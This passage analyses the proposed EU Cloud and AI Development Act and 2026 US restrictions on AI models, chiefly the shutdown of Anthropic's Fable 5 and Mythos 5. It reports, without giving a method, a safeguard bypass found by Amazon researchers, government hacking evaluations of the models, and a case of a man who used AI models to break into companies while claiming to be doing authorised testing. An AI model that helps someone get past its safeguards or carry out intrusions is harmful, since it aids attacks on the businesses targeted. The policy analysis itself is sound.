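A foreign-controlled company can qualify for level 3 only if the Commission has approved its home country. That country must protect personal data adequately, keep its cloud market open to European companies, and have no measures to make providers disrupt their service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States can hardly meet this test after the order against Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has acknowledged that the top levels would be very difficult for American firms while the CLOUD Act remains in force. That law lets US authorities demand data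 from American companies wherever they store it.

Friendly countries may also struggle to gain approval. While preparing the law, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Britain has its own sanctions regime, which binds British companies, so its approval could depend on whether EU law accepts the measures Britain imposes. Very few countries would qualify under a strict reading of the approval criteria, but a loose reading would weaken the protection.

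**Level 4** allows no foreign exceptions. The provider must also show that nobody outside the EU has effective control over how its software components are designed and maintained. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips without anyone having to ask how it would replace them.

American cloud companies call ownership tests discriminatory, while Rikap and Stan doubt that this one is strict enough. The instructions for auditors partly address that doubt. An auditor would trace shareholders to the ultimate owners and examine who can appoint directors, veto strategic decisions or exert influence through commercial or financial links. A minority stake with a veto could therefore count as control. A European company that merely depends on an American supplier's technology is harder to judge, and only level 4 tests directly for control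 over the software.

### Who would need which level

Every public body covered by the Act would need at least level 1. Member states and EU institutions would have to assess which of their activities need a higher level within a year of the law's entry into force, and again every two years. They would look for activities that help preserve "public order" in areas such as energy, health, transport, defence, policing and border control. For each one, they would consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state read them or interrupted the service. A town library's booking system would probably stay at level 1, while a police database would need level 2, 3 or 4.

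The phrase "public order" has a legal purpose. The EU has promised trading partners access to its public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement, which allows exceptions necessary to protect public order. Tying the higher levels to public order therefore gives the European Commission a defence against accusations of protectionism. The defence is fairly good for a police database but weaker for level 1, which would apply to almost every public purchase whether or not anyone had found a risk. However, the large American companies can meet level 1.

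Governments could reach different conclusions about similar work. Inside Global Tech expects them to diverge significantly, and warns that authorities may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need. The Commission would set a common method and could overrule an assessment it considered inadequate. If an activity needed a different service, the public body would have at most 12 months to move. That would be difficult for a hospital with several hundred connected systems, yet far too slow if an order took effect the same day.

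The draft also contains three exceptions. A public body could buy a service without the required level if no recognised service could do the job and no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions could prevent a public body from having to stop an essential service, but they would also make the rules weakest in the markets where dependence is greatest, because those markets lack alternatives.

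Private companies would face no immediate duty. A bank or electricity company could carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make this compulsory in particular sectors. Eurosmart (2026), an industry association, proposes making both assessments and the use of level 3 or 4 services mandatory for organisations in highly critical sectors. A privately owned power station can matter more to public order than most ministries, so treating public and private organisations differently is hard to defend on security grounds. But Eurosmart's proposal would also greatly enlarge the market reserved for European suppliers, and the companies that had to switch would bear the cost.

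### Who would check the providers

For level 1, a provider would assess itself and send the evidence to the authority in the member state where it has its main establishment. Small and medium-sized companies would get automatic recognition. For the other levels, the provider would choose and pay an independent auditor, whose fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could not have sold the provider related services in the previous year, or audited it under the same rules in the previous ten years. An auditor would have to review the findings every year.

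The authority would then have 60 days to examine the application, and other member states would have another 60 days to object. If they couldn't agree, the Commission would decide. These checks matter because many of the largest American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, which depends on them for tax revenue and jobs. An Irish regulator could have to judge whether those companies are sufficiently insulated from the US government. Authorities elsewhere could challenge its decision, but only the Irish one could enforce the rules against a company established there.

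The draft allows auditors to use tests as evidence, but it doesn't require a trial period in which the provider operates without its foreign parent. Such a trial matters most at Level 2, where the case for accepting an American company depends entirely on whether it can keep operating against the US government's wishes.

### How far the levels cover AI models

The assurance levels cover the delivery of AI over the internet but not the model itself. The European Commission explains in the Act's introductory recitals that on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system counts as a cloud computing service, but the system and its underlying model do not. An auditor would therefore examine the company that runs the chatbot, the location of its servers and the path of the user's data, but not the origin of the weights or what the developer trained into them.

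The levels would not apply to a ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because it isn't buying a cloud service. If the ministry rented the same model from a European cloud company, the company would have to meet the required level, but the model could be French, American or Chinese.

It is less clear whether the level 4 requirements cover models. The provider must show that no foreign company controls the development of its software components, and a layman would call a model software. A level 4 service could offer a Chinese model to a defence ministry if the exclusion in the recital prevails, but would need a European one if models count as components. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but don't create obligations by themselves, and the binding articles don't mention the exclusion. Parliament and the Council would do well to settle the matter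 in an article, since the Commission's policy paper calls the scheme a "cloud and AI sovereignty framework", which suggests wider coverage than the draft provides.

### Would the Act have protected a ministry in June?

Suppose the Act had already applied on 12 June 2026, and an interior ministry was using Claude Fable 5, one of the two models covered by the American order, as a hosted service. Its staff were using it to draft routine memos and analyse reports on border security.

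The memos would probably have needed only level 1. An American provider could have met the criteria with a European subsidiary, European servers and the right data policy. None of these would have stopped the US government from ending the service, and the ministry would have lost access to the model along with everyone else.

Border security is one of the areas in which the ministry might have needed level 2 or higher. At level 2, the provider would have had to show that a foreign state couldn't disrupt the service or make the provider enforce that state's restrictions. Anthropic could not have shown this for a service it ran itself, because it had to obey the order. A careful auditor would have rejected the service, so the ministry would never have had the model for this work. If a careless auditor had accepted it, the ministry would have lost the model in June and might have been able to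 claim compensation from the provider for breaking the rules.

A legally separate European company could have kept the model running by holding a copy of the weights on its own servers and operating the service without help from the United States. But Anthropic would have had to give another company its most valuable file. American export rules can also apply to technology after it leaves the country, so the European operator might have needed a US licence to continue.

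Levels 3 and 4 would have excluded Anthropic because of its ownership. A European company that passed the ministry's questions on to Anthropic would also have failed, because Anthropic would have been a subcontractor handling sensitive information. The ministry could still have tried to use an exception by arguing that no recognised service offered a model of comparable ability. If that had succeeded, the Act would not have reduced the ministry's exposure in June.

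The most useful protection in the draft is probably the modest requirement that, from level 2, providers have a documented migration plan for security-relevant foreign software, in case the vendor fails or a third country imposes restrictions. With a tested plan, the ministry could have switched to another model within hours. However, the exclusion of models makes it unclear whether the plan would have had to cover the model, the only part of the service that disappeared in June. The Act would have kept the ministry from relying on Claude Fable 5 for its most sensitive work, but would not have given it an equally good alternative.

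### European value in public tenders

A separate rule would favour bidders that contribute to European industry. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for "Union added value", which includes using hardware, software or models developed in the EU and strengthening European supply chains. Unlike the assurance levels, this rule takes a model's origin into account. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the duty would apply to contracts of any value.

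The added-value criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive". The recitals recommend, but do not require, a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Even 15 points can decide a close contest. Suppose an American bidder earns 92 of the 105 points for price and quality and 2 for added value, while a European bidder earns 82 and 13. The European company wins by 95 to 94, despite scoring ten points lower on price and quality.

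American complaints of protectionism are more convincing here than against the higher assurance levels, because a bidder can lose points without posing any security risk. But the preference is limited, and depends more on what companies do in Europe than on who owns them. Inside Global Tech notes that it could encourage global companies to move more research and manufacturing to the EU. An American developer with a large laboratory in Munich might score quite well, so European providers that want ownership to count may find the rule too generous. The rule also would not stop a US order from reaching the laboratory's parent company.

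The Act would also let the Commission buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national authorities, once at least two member states had signed an agreement. Participants would pay a fee, which the Commission estimates would average 2% of their spending. This would let small countries such as Malta bargain jointly, and the Commission could insist on notice periods or help with switching. Another scheme, the EuroCloud Federation, would let public bodies share spare computing capacity. Sharing would be voluntary, so Malta could ask for French capacity in a crisis but would have no right to it.

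### Computing power and frontier models

The EU already supports 19 "AI factories", centres that give universities and young companies free or subsidised time on supercomputers. The European Commission said in June that these and 13 smaller "antennas" were gradually becoming operational. The seven gigafactories now planned would be much larger. Each would need computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, for a total of at least 525,000. The call for tenders had not yet opened in June.

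The Commission describes the gigafactories as "immune to foreign interference". European ownership and law could protect the data and the day-to-day running of the centres, but not their supply of new chips.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would reserve some public computing power for "frontier AI priority projects". At least three member states would have to pool computing time for a project, and the EU would at least match their contribution if it had enough capacity. The three-state minimum would spread the benefits and may reassure smaller countries, but it could slow projects down in a field where a model can lose its lead within months.

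The draft defines frontier AI as models that "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art, so a European model could receive support while still some way behind the leaders. This is realistic, but the Commission could count a project as a success without Europe having a model that matches the state of the art.

An industrial blueprint of 30 November 2026 goes further and sets Europe a target of 15% of the world's compute. National strategies under the Act would also have to be consistent with an existing goal that at least 75% of EU companies adopt cloud services, big data and AI. Civil society groups doubt the value of adoption targets. A company counts towards the 75% goal even if it buys everything from an American supplier, so until European alternatives are good enough, faster adoption could increase the dependence the Commission wants to reduce.

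### Money committed and money announced

Most of the large sums in the June package are estimates of what Europe needs to invest. They don't show that governments or companies have agreed to pay.

| Purpose | Amount | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Chips Act | About €80 billion | Public and private commitments announced; about €52 billion being implemented |
| Pilot lines for new chips | €3.7 billion | Invested |
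| Semiconductor industry | A further €120 billion | Estimated need |
| Data centres | About €200 billion by 2036 | Estimated need, mostly from private investors |
| Cloud and AI initiatives, AI factories and gigafactories | €100 billion | Estimated need |
| Open-source strategy | €2 billion over seven years | Estimated need, public and private |
| InvestAI, a programme for AI investment | €200 billion | Amount the Commission aims to mobilise |

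These figures can't simply be added together, because InvestAI and the estimates for AI infrastructure partly cover the same investment. Spending can also fall well short of announcements. About 35% of the investment announced under the first Chips Act had not reached implementation by June, and Europe's share of world chip production was still around 10%. Chip factories take years to build, so this doesn't prove that the policy failed, but it is a reason to be cautious about the next €120 billion.

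The Act's own budget is tiny by comparison. The European Commission asks for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, 15 of whom it would move from existing work. Users' fees would pay for the purchasing scheme and the EuroCloud Federation. Support for frontier AI and other research "may" come from EU programmes. Much of the future public money depends on a European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In June, both the fund and the budget were still proposals. The Commission accepts that public money can't close the gap and that Europe has too little private capital for fast-growing technology companies.

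### After the June order

The Commission responded to the American order by saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". This was a mild objection, given that the order had just cut off European users. The Commission accepted that a government may restrict a dangerous model, and disputed only the unequal treatment of allies. It has good reason to be careful, because its own Act would treat suppliers differently according to who controls them. It can argue that refusing to buy a service is less drastic than withdrawing one that people already use, and that its proposal provides for notice, criteria and a right to challenge decisions. Mondaq reports that the Commission also thought the episode vindicated its strategy. The order confirmed the danger of relying on one foreign supplier, but it restricted the model, which is the part of an AI service that the assurance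 levels don't cover.

On 3 August 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council had yet to discuss the Act and that its text could still change. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main political battles. The result matters particularly to Ireland because the package would make it easier to build data centres there but put many of the American companies based there at a disadvantage in sensitive public contracts.

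William Fry's lawyers think the draft is unlikely to be adopted before 2027. It would apply one year after entering into force, and the first risk assessments would be due by the same date. Public bodies would then have up to 12 months to change providers. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, a ministry with an unsuitable service might not have to leave it until mid-2029, three years after the order that cut off Claude Fable 5.

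## How governments restrict access to AI models

The US government had tried to decide which countries could have American AI models before the June order. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports and controlled exports of model weights. The weight controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which hardly any model had reached at the time, unless the developer had already published the weights. Companies from the closest US allies would largely have been exempt. Companies from most other countries would have needed a licence, and those from China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused one.

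The diffusion rule covered a model's weights but not its use (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A bank in Warsaw could still have used an American model over the internet. It would have needed a licence only to hold the weights on its own machines, an option the leading American developers do not offer to ordinary customers.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". According to the Harvard Law Review, this removed the only export classification that would have covered model weights. When the Commerce Department wanted to act against a particular model a year later, it had to improvise a control.

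### Four instruments

Governments can control chips or model weights, deny people of certain nationalities access to hosted models, or limit a model's release to approved partners. These measures take effect at different speeds and have different gaps.

| Instrument | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | New training and large-scale hosting abroad, over months or years | Work on chips already installed; use of finished models over the internet |
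| Control of weights | A foreign company lawfully running its own copy | Hosted access; use of weights that someone has stolen or published |
| Denial of hosted access by nationality | Use by law-abiding foreigners, within hours | Misuse by citizens, or by foreigners with a borrowed account |
| Trusted-partner release | Use by everyone off the list | Leaks through a listed partner; a rival reaching the same ability |

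Under earlier chip controls, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could still rent them in another country. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to prevent this by extending the licence requirement to large rentals. Its threshold is only about 1% of the computing power planned for a single European gigafactory, which is low enough to cover a serious training run. A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several data centres, but spreading one training run across distant sites is slow and difficult.

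The November rule depends on who owns the company renting the chips, not the nationality of the people using them, so a Chinese engineer working for a French company can still use the chips it rents. The rule restricts the means of making and running models, but it does not stop a Chinese user from opening an account with an American chatbot. Anthropic already prohibits use of its products from within China under its own company policy.

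Government controls on model weights bind the developer and anyone who obtains the weights legitimately. They provide grounds to prosecute thieves, but preventing theft depends on the developer's own security. The other two instruments apply to hosted access, and the US government used both in June 2026.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

Anthropic had been restricting its strongest models itself since April, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and institutions. It considered the model too good at finding software security flaws to distribute more widely. In a trusted-partner release like this one, a short list of vetted organisations gets a model before, or instead of, the public. Organisations can join Anthropic's scheme, called Project Glasswing, only by invitation. It had about 200 member firms by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco,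 Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Anthropic chose which organisations could access Mythos, but the government monitored the list. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House threatened export controls around the start of June, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic removed it without being threatened.

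On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody objected.

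Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said they phoned at 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline for taking both models down. The written directive followed at 5.21 p.m.

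The directive required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It made no exception for the company's staff, many of whom were born abroad. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the letter also threatened prosecution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A customer's email address, payment card and location do not reveal their citizenship. By about 10 p.m., all users, including Americans, had lost access to Fable 5.

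On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order. A second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so access now depended on a person's employer, not their nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

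The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Anthropic had at first decided by itself who could join the scheme, but the government now also had a say.

In June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off American voters and businesses, which gave it a reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future ban on foreigners will harm Americans much less and may last much longer.

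### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found the bypass. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort. One told Axios that Anthropic had released the model despite knowing that someone could get past its safeguards.

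Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but the publication could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the order.

Anthropic denied that the bypass was serious. It said the bypass was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one particular behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 that would unlock a range of dangerous abilities. It argued that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses today, so a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow flaw would stop all new releases. Anthropic also objected to the procedure, saying the letter gave no details of the security concern, although it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent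 process set out in law.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from tests it ran over the following two weeks. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could get the same capabilities elsewhere, even with Fable 5 denied to foreigners. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

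Anthropic was testing its own product, and its results concern only the behaviour in that report. Officials could reasonably worry that if outsiders had found one gap within two days of the launch, others would find a wider one. But that worry does not explain why the order singled out foreigners. An American criminal could use the same bypass and would have kept access under the order, and a hostile intelligence service can use an American's account. The most likely explanation is that the administration wanted the model withdrawn and that export law, which deals with foreigners, was the quickest power it had.

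Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the assessment. Other departments did not review the order, because a letter of this kind does not need such a review. Less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order, so any evaluation of the bypass itself must have been brief, though the government had also tested the model before launch.

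The legal grounds also fit the order poorly. Mayer Brown identifies a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such hacking abilities could plausibly interest those services, but finds no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Canada, for example, is not one of the listed countries, so that power does not cover even its intelligence services, let alone a Canadian legal assistant.

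Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that a model's answers are "informational materials" of the kind that US sanctions law protects. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead. HSF Kramer's lawyers think this may have been faster than going to court, and they are probably right, since the controls were gone in 18 days. But negotiating does not test in court whether the government has the power it claims.

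As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for official testing, and dedicated staff for joint research. The filter addressed the flaw that had caused the dispute, but the other commitments go well beyond it and fit closely with a scheme that the White House had announced ten days before the directive.

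### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order instructs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models pass a certain threshold and become "covered frontier models". The threshold is also secret, although officials may share their assessments with developers.

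The order then calls for officials to design a voluntary framework. It would let developers ask whether a model they are working on is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. According to the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

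The order's bar on licensing means only that its section on frontier models creates no power to require a licence. The Commerce Department can still use its powers under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves. The June directive therefore did not breach the order, even though it required Anthropic to get the government's permission to serve most of the world.

The order is partly meant to spread access. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Giving defenders early access makes sense if a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could fall short if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to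 find the risks. It adds that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company affected. Before the framework existed, two White House offices asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The government had acted in Anthropic's case three days after launch.

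OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had told the government which partners would take part. It said it had agreed because this looked like the best route to a wide release within weeks. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

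OpenAI rated the model below its critical threshold for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete one. However, it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill, and an administration official had told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

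The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began. It had not used an export control or issued a formal order, but prospective customers in Europe or the United States would have had trouble distinguishing the process from a licence application.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. Most public information about it comes from leaks. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing sources, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Officials from several agencies would share a 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

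It is unclear from the reports who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government can be one. For an allied cybersecurity agency, this is the most important question in the document. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed it as unanswered on 13 October, when the document remained unpublished.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that unclassified information need not be broadcast to everyone. Hiding the tests is reasonable, since a developer or an adversary who knew them could prepare for them, but that reason does not apply to deadlines, the criteria for partners or a way to contest a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while smaller laboratories did not know whether the rules would apply to them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its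 AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This is realistic for weights already downloaded, but it also lets developers avoid the review by releasing a model's weights openly, the only form of release that can't be reversed. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in early August that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. To work, a review of these models would have to take place before their weights are published.

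The administration's tone changed in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. Trump called this self-policing. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to write these steps into law.

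Crowell & Moring describe the accord as covering how companies supervise their models, not who may use them. So a company that had signed it in May could still have received the letter of 12 June. The accord could make restrictions less frequent if outside auditors catch problems earlier and officials trust their findings.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the US government now licenses frontier models. Adam Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. He argues that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, and that the threat of export controls like those on Anthropic makes other companies cooperate. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration,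 but its argument relies on public events and officials' own statements.

Kessler's testimony is the strongest of these. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "voluntary". A person familiar with the June events had predicted more bluntly to Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

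The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the wording of the order supports this. OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary. No law requires developers to submit a model, and one that refused would have a reasonable case in court because it is unclear whether hosted access counts as an export. Officials can add that smaller companies and developers of open models release what they like, and that a government intent on control would probably not have agreed to the September accord.

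These replies show that the system has limits, but the few companies it targets still face the threat. A laboratory preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in June, can't easily spend a year in litigation with its main product switched off. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July with closed models from the leading American laboratories. It is less certain that the term describes a lasting system, since the evidence comes from two launches within three weeks of each other. A better test would be a leading developer releasing a covered model without going through the review.

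If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to applicants, who can ordinarily read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. Conner worries that officials could secretly give one political party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. There is no sign that they have done so, but outsiders would not know if they had. The administration is also badly placed to ask for trust, because it was already in court with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

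Conner wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and asks Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the shutdown. The two critics and the administration agree that a government may sometimes need to block a release. A law would not necessarily help foreigners, though, because Congress could write a transparent statute that gives Americans a hearing but Europeans only a notice.

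### Chinese models and Chinese restrictions

The American measures against Anthropic and OpenAI don't apply to Chinese open-weight models, so the US government has considered restricting Americans' use of those models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several ideas. One would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations with which Americans may not trade in controlled goods without a licence. A third was an official warning against using the models. In August, Axios described the question as "far from resolved".

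Such measures would work against a bank or a cloud company, which has to obey regulators. They would do little to stop a programmer with a copy of the model on a private computer, and nothing to stop users in Europe unless the US government also put pressure on European cloud providers.

China has also tried to keep AI technology and confidential information from leaving the country. In August 2020, its commerce and science ministries began requiring a licence to export algorithms that recommend content to users, along with some speech technology. The US government was then trying to force the sale of TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say in any deal that included the app's algorithm. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal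 confidential information.

Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, but the weights don't show how a laboratory chose its data, which experiments failed or what it plans to build next. Researchers who travel abroad take that knowledge with them and could be hired there, so advising them to stay at home can still serve a purpose.

A limit on publishing model weights is the Chinese restriction most relevant to European users. Beijing could impose one through the export list it used in 2020 and would not need to show that a model was dangerous. Europeans would notice the limit only when a model's next version appeared as a hosted service in China or did not appear at all.

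## What restricted access does to those inside and outside it

Governments usually defend a foreign-national restriction, a rule that denies a model to people by citizenship wherever they are, on grounds of national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that reason for the June order. According to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could end up with the models. The argument needs four premises:

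1. The model gives attackers something they do not already have.
2. Nationality is a good guide to who is dangerous.
3. The people excluded cannot get the same abilities elsewhere.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the harm done.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if a hostile agency can download an equally good model from another country, the restriction hinders foreign defenders but not the agency.

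### What the models add to an attacker's abilities

Anthropic's tests after the order suggest that the bypass Amazon reported gave attackers nothing new, since weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the order, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the head of export controls told Congress that the order was based on CAISI's assessment.

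The model underneath the safeguards does have unusual abilities. AISI, the British institute, tested Mythos Preview, the April predecessor of Mythos 5, on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also runs "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete a second simulation. These networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of what the model could do to a small firm with poor security than to a well-guarded bank.

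These findings are compatible, because Anthropic tested what one bypass unlocked and AISI tested what the model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the first premise is true of Mythos 5, but true of Fable 5 only if someone can get past most of its safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Nobody had found a bypass that broad by the end of June. Officials were therefore acting on the fear that someone might find one, which is a legitimate reason for caution but a weaker one than a demonstrated danger.

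Many attackers don't need a frontier model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two models from late 2025. Security researchers who obtained his files found that his prompts were vague and showed little skill, and that the AI did most of the technical work. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions one model objected once and the other nine times. Mythos 5 would add little for someone like him, whose victims were already easy to attack, but more for a group that wants to break into well-protected software and lacks the experts to do it.

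### Nationality as a guide to danger

The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a rule barring all foreign nationals from access excludes several billion people who pose no danger, along with nearly every hostile foreign agent. It does not stop hostile Americans or people who use someone else's account.

A narrower rule against citizens of a few adversary states would be easier to defend, because an intelligence service can put pressure on its country's citizens abroad, for instance through relatives at home. US law already makes some such distinctions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that some export licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Yet under US arms export rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from receiving technical data about weapons. A company can screen employees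 for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, business ties and other signs that they might pass the data on. A hosted model with safeguards does not seem to need a cruder test than weapons data does.

Excluding allies also shuts out people who help the United States understand the danger. Much of the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities comes from AISI, a British agency. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested a new Chinese model.

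The administration dropped the nationality test for approved organisations in its 26 June letter. According to Axios, it wrote that the Commerce Department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. If a foreign engineer at an approved American company was an acceptable risk two weeks after the order, the engineer's citizenship had not made the model dangerous.

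### What outsiders can get elsewhere

Outsiders have plenty of alternatives for routine hacking, but in the summer of 2026 no model they could download was as good as the restricted ones at the hardest tasks.

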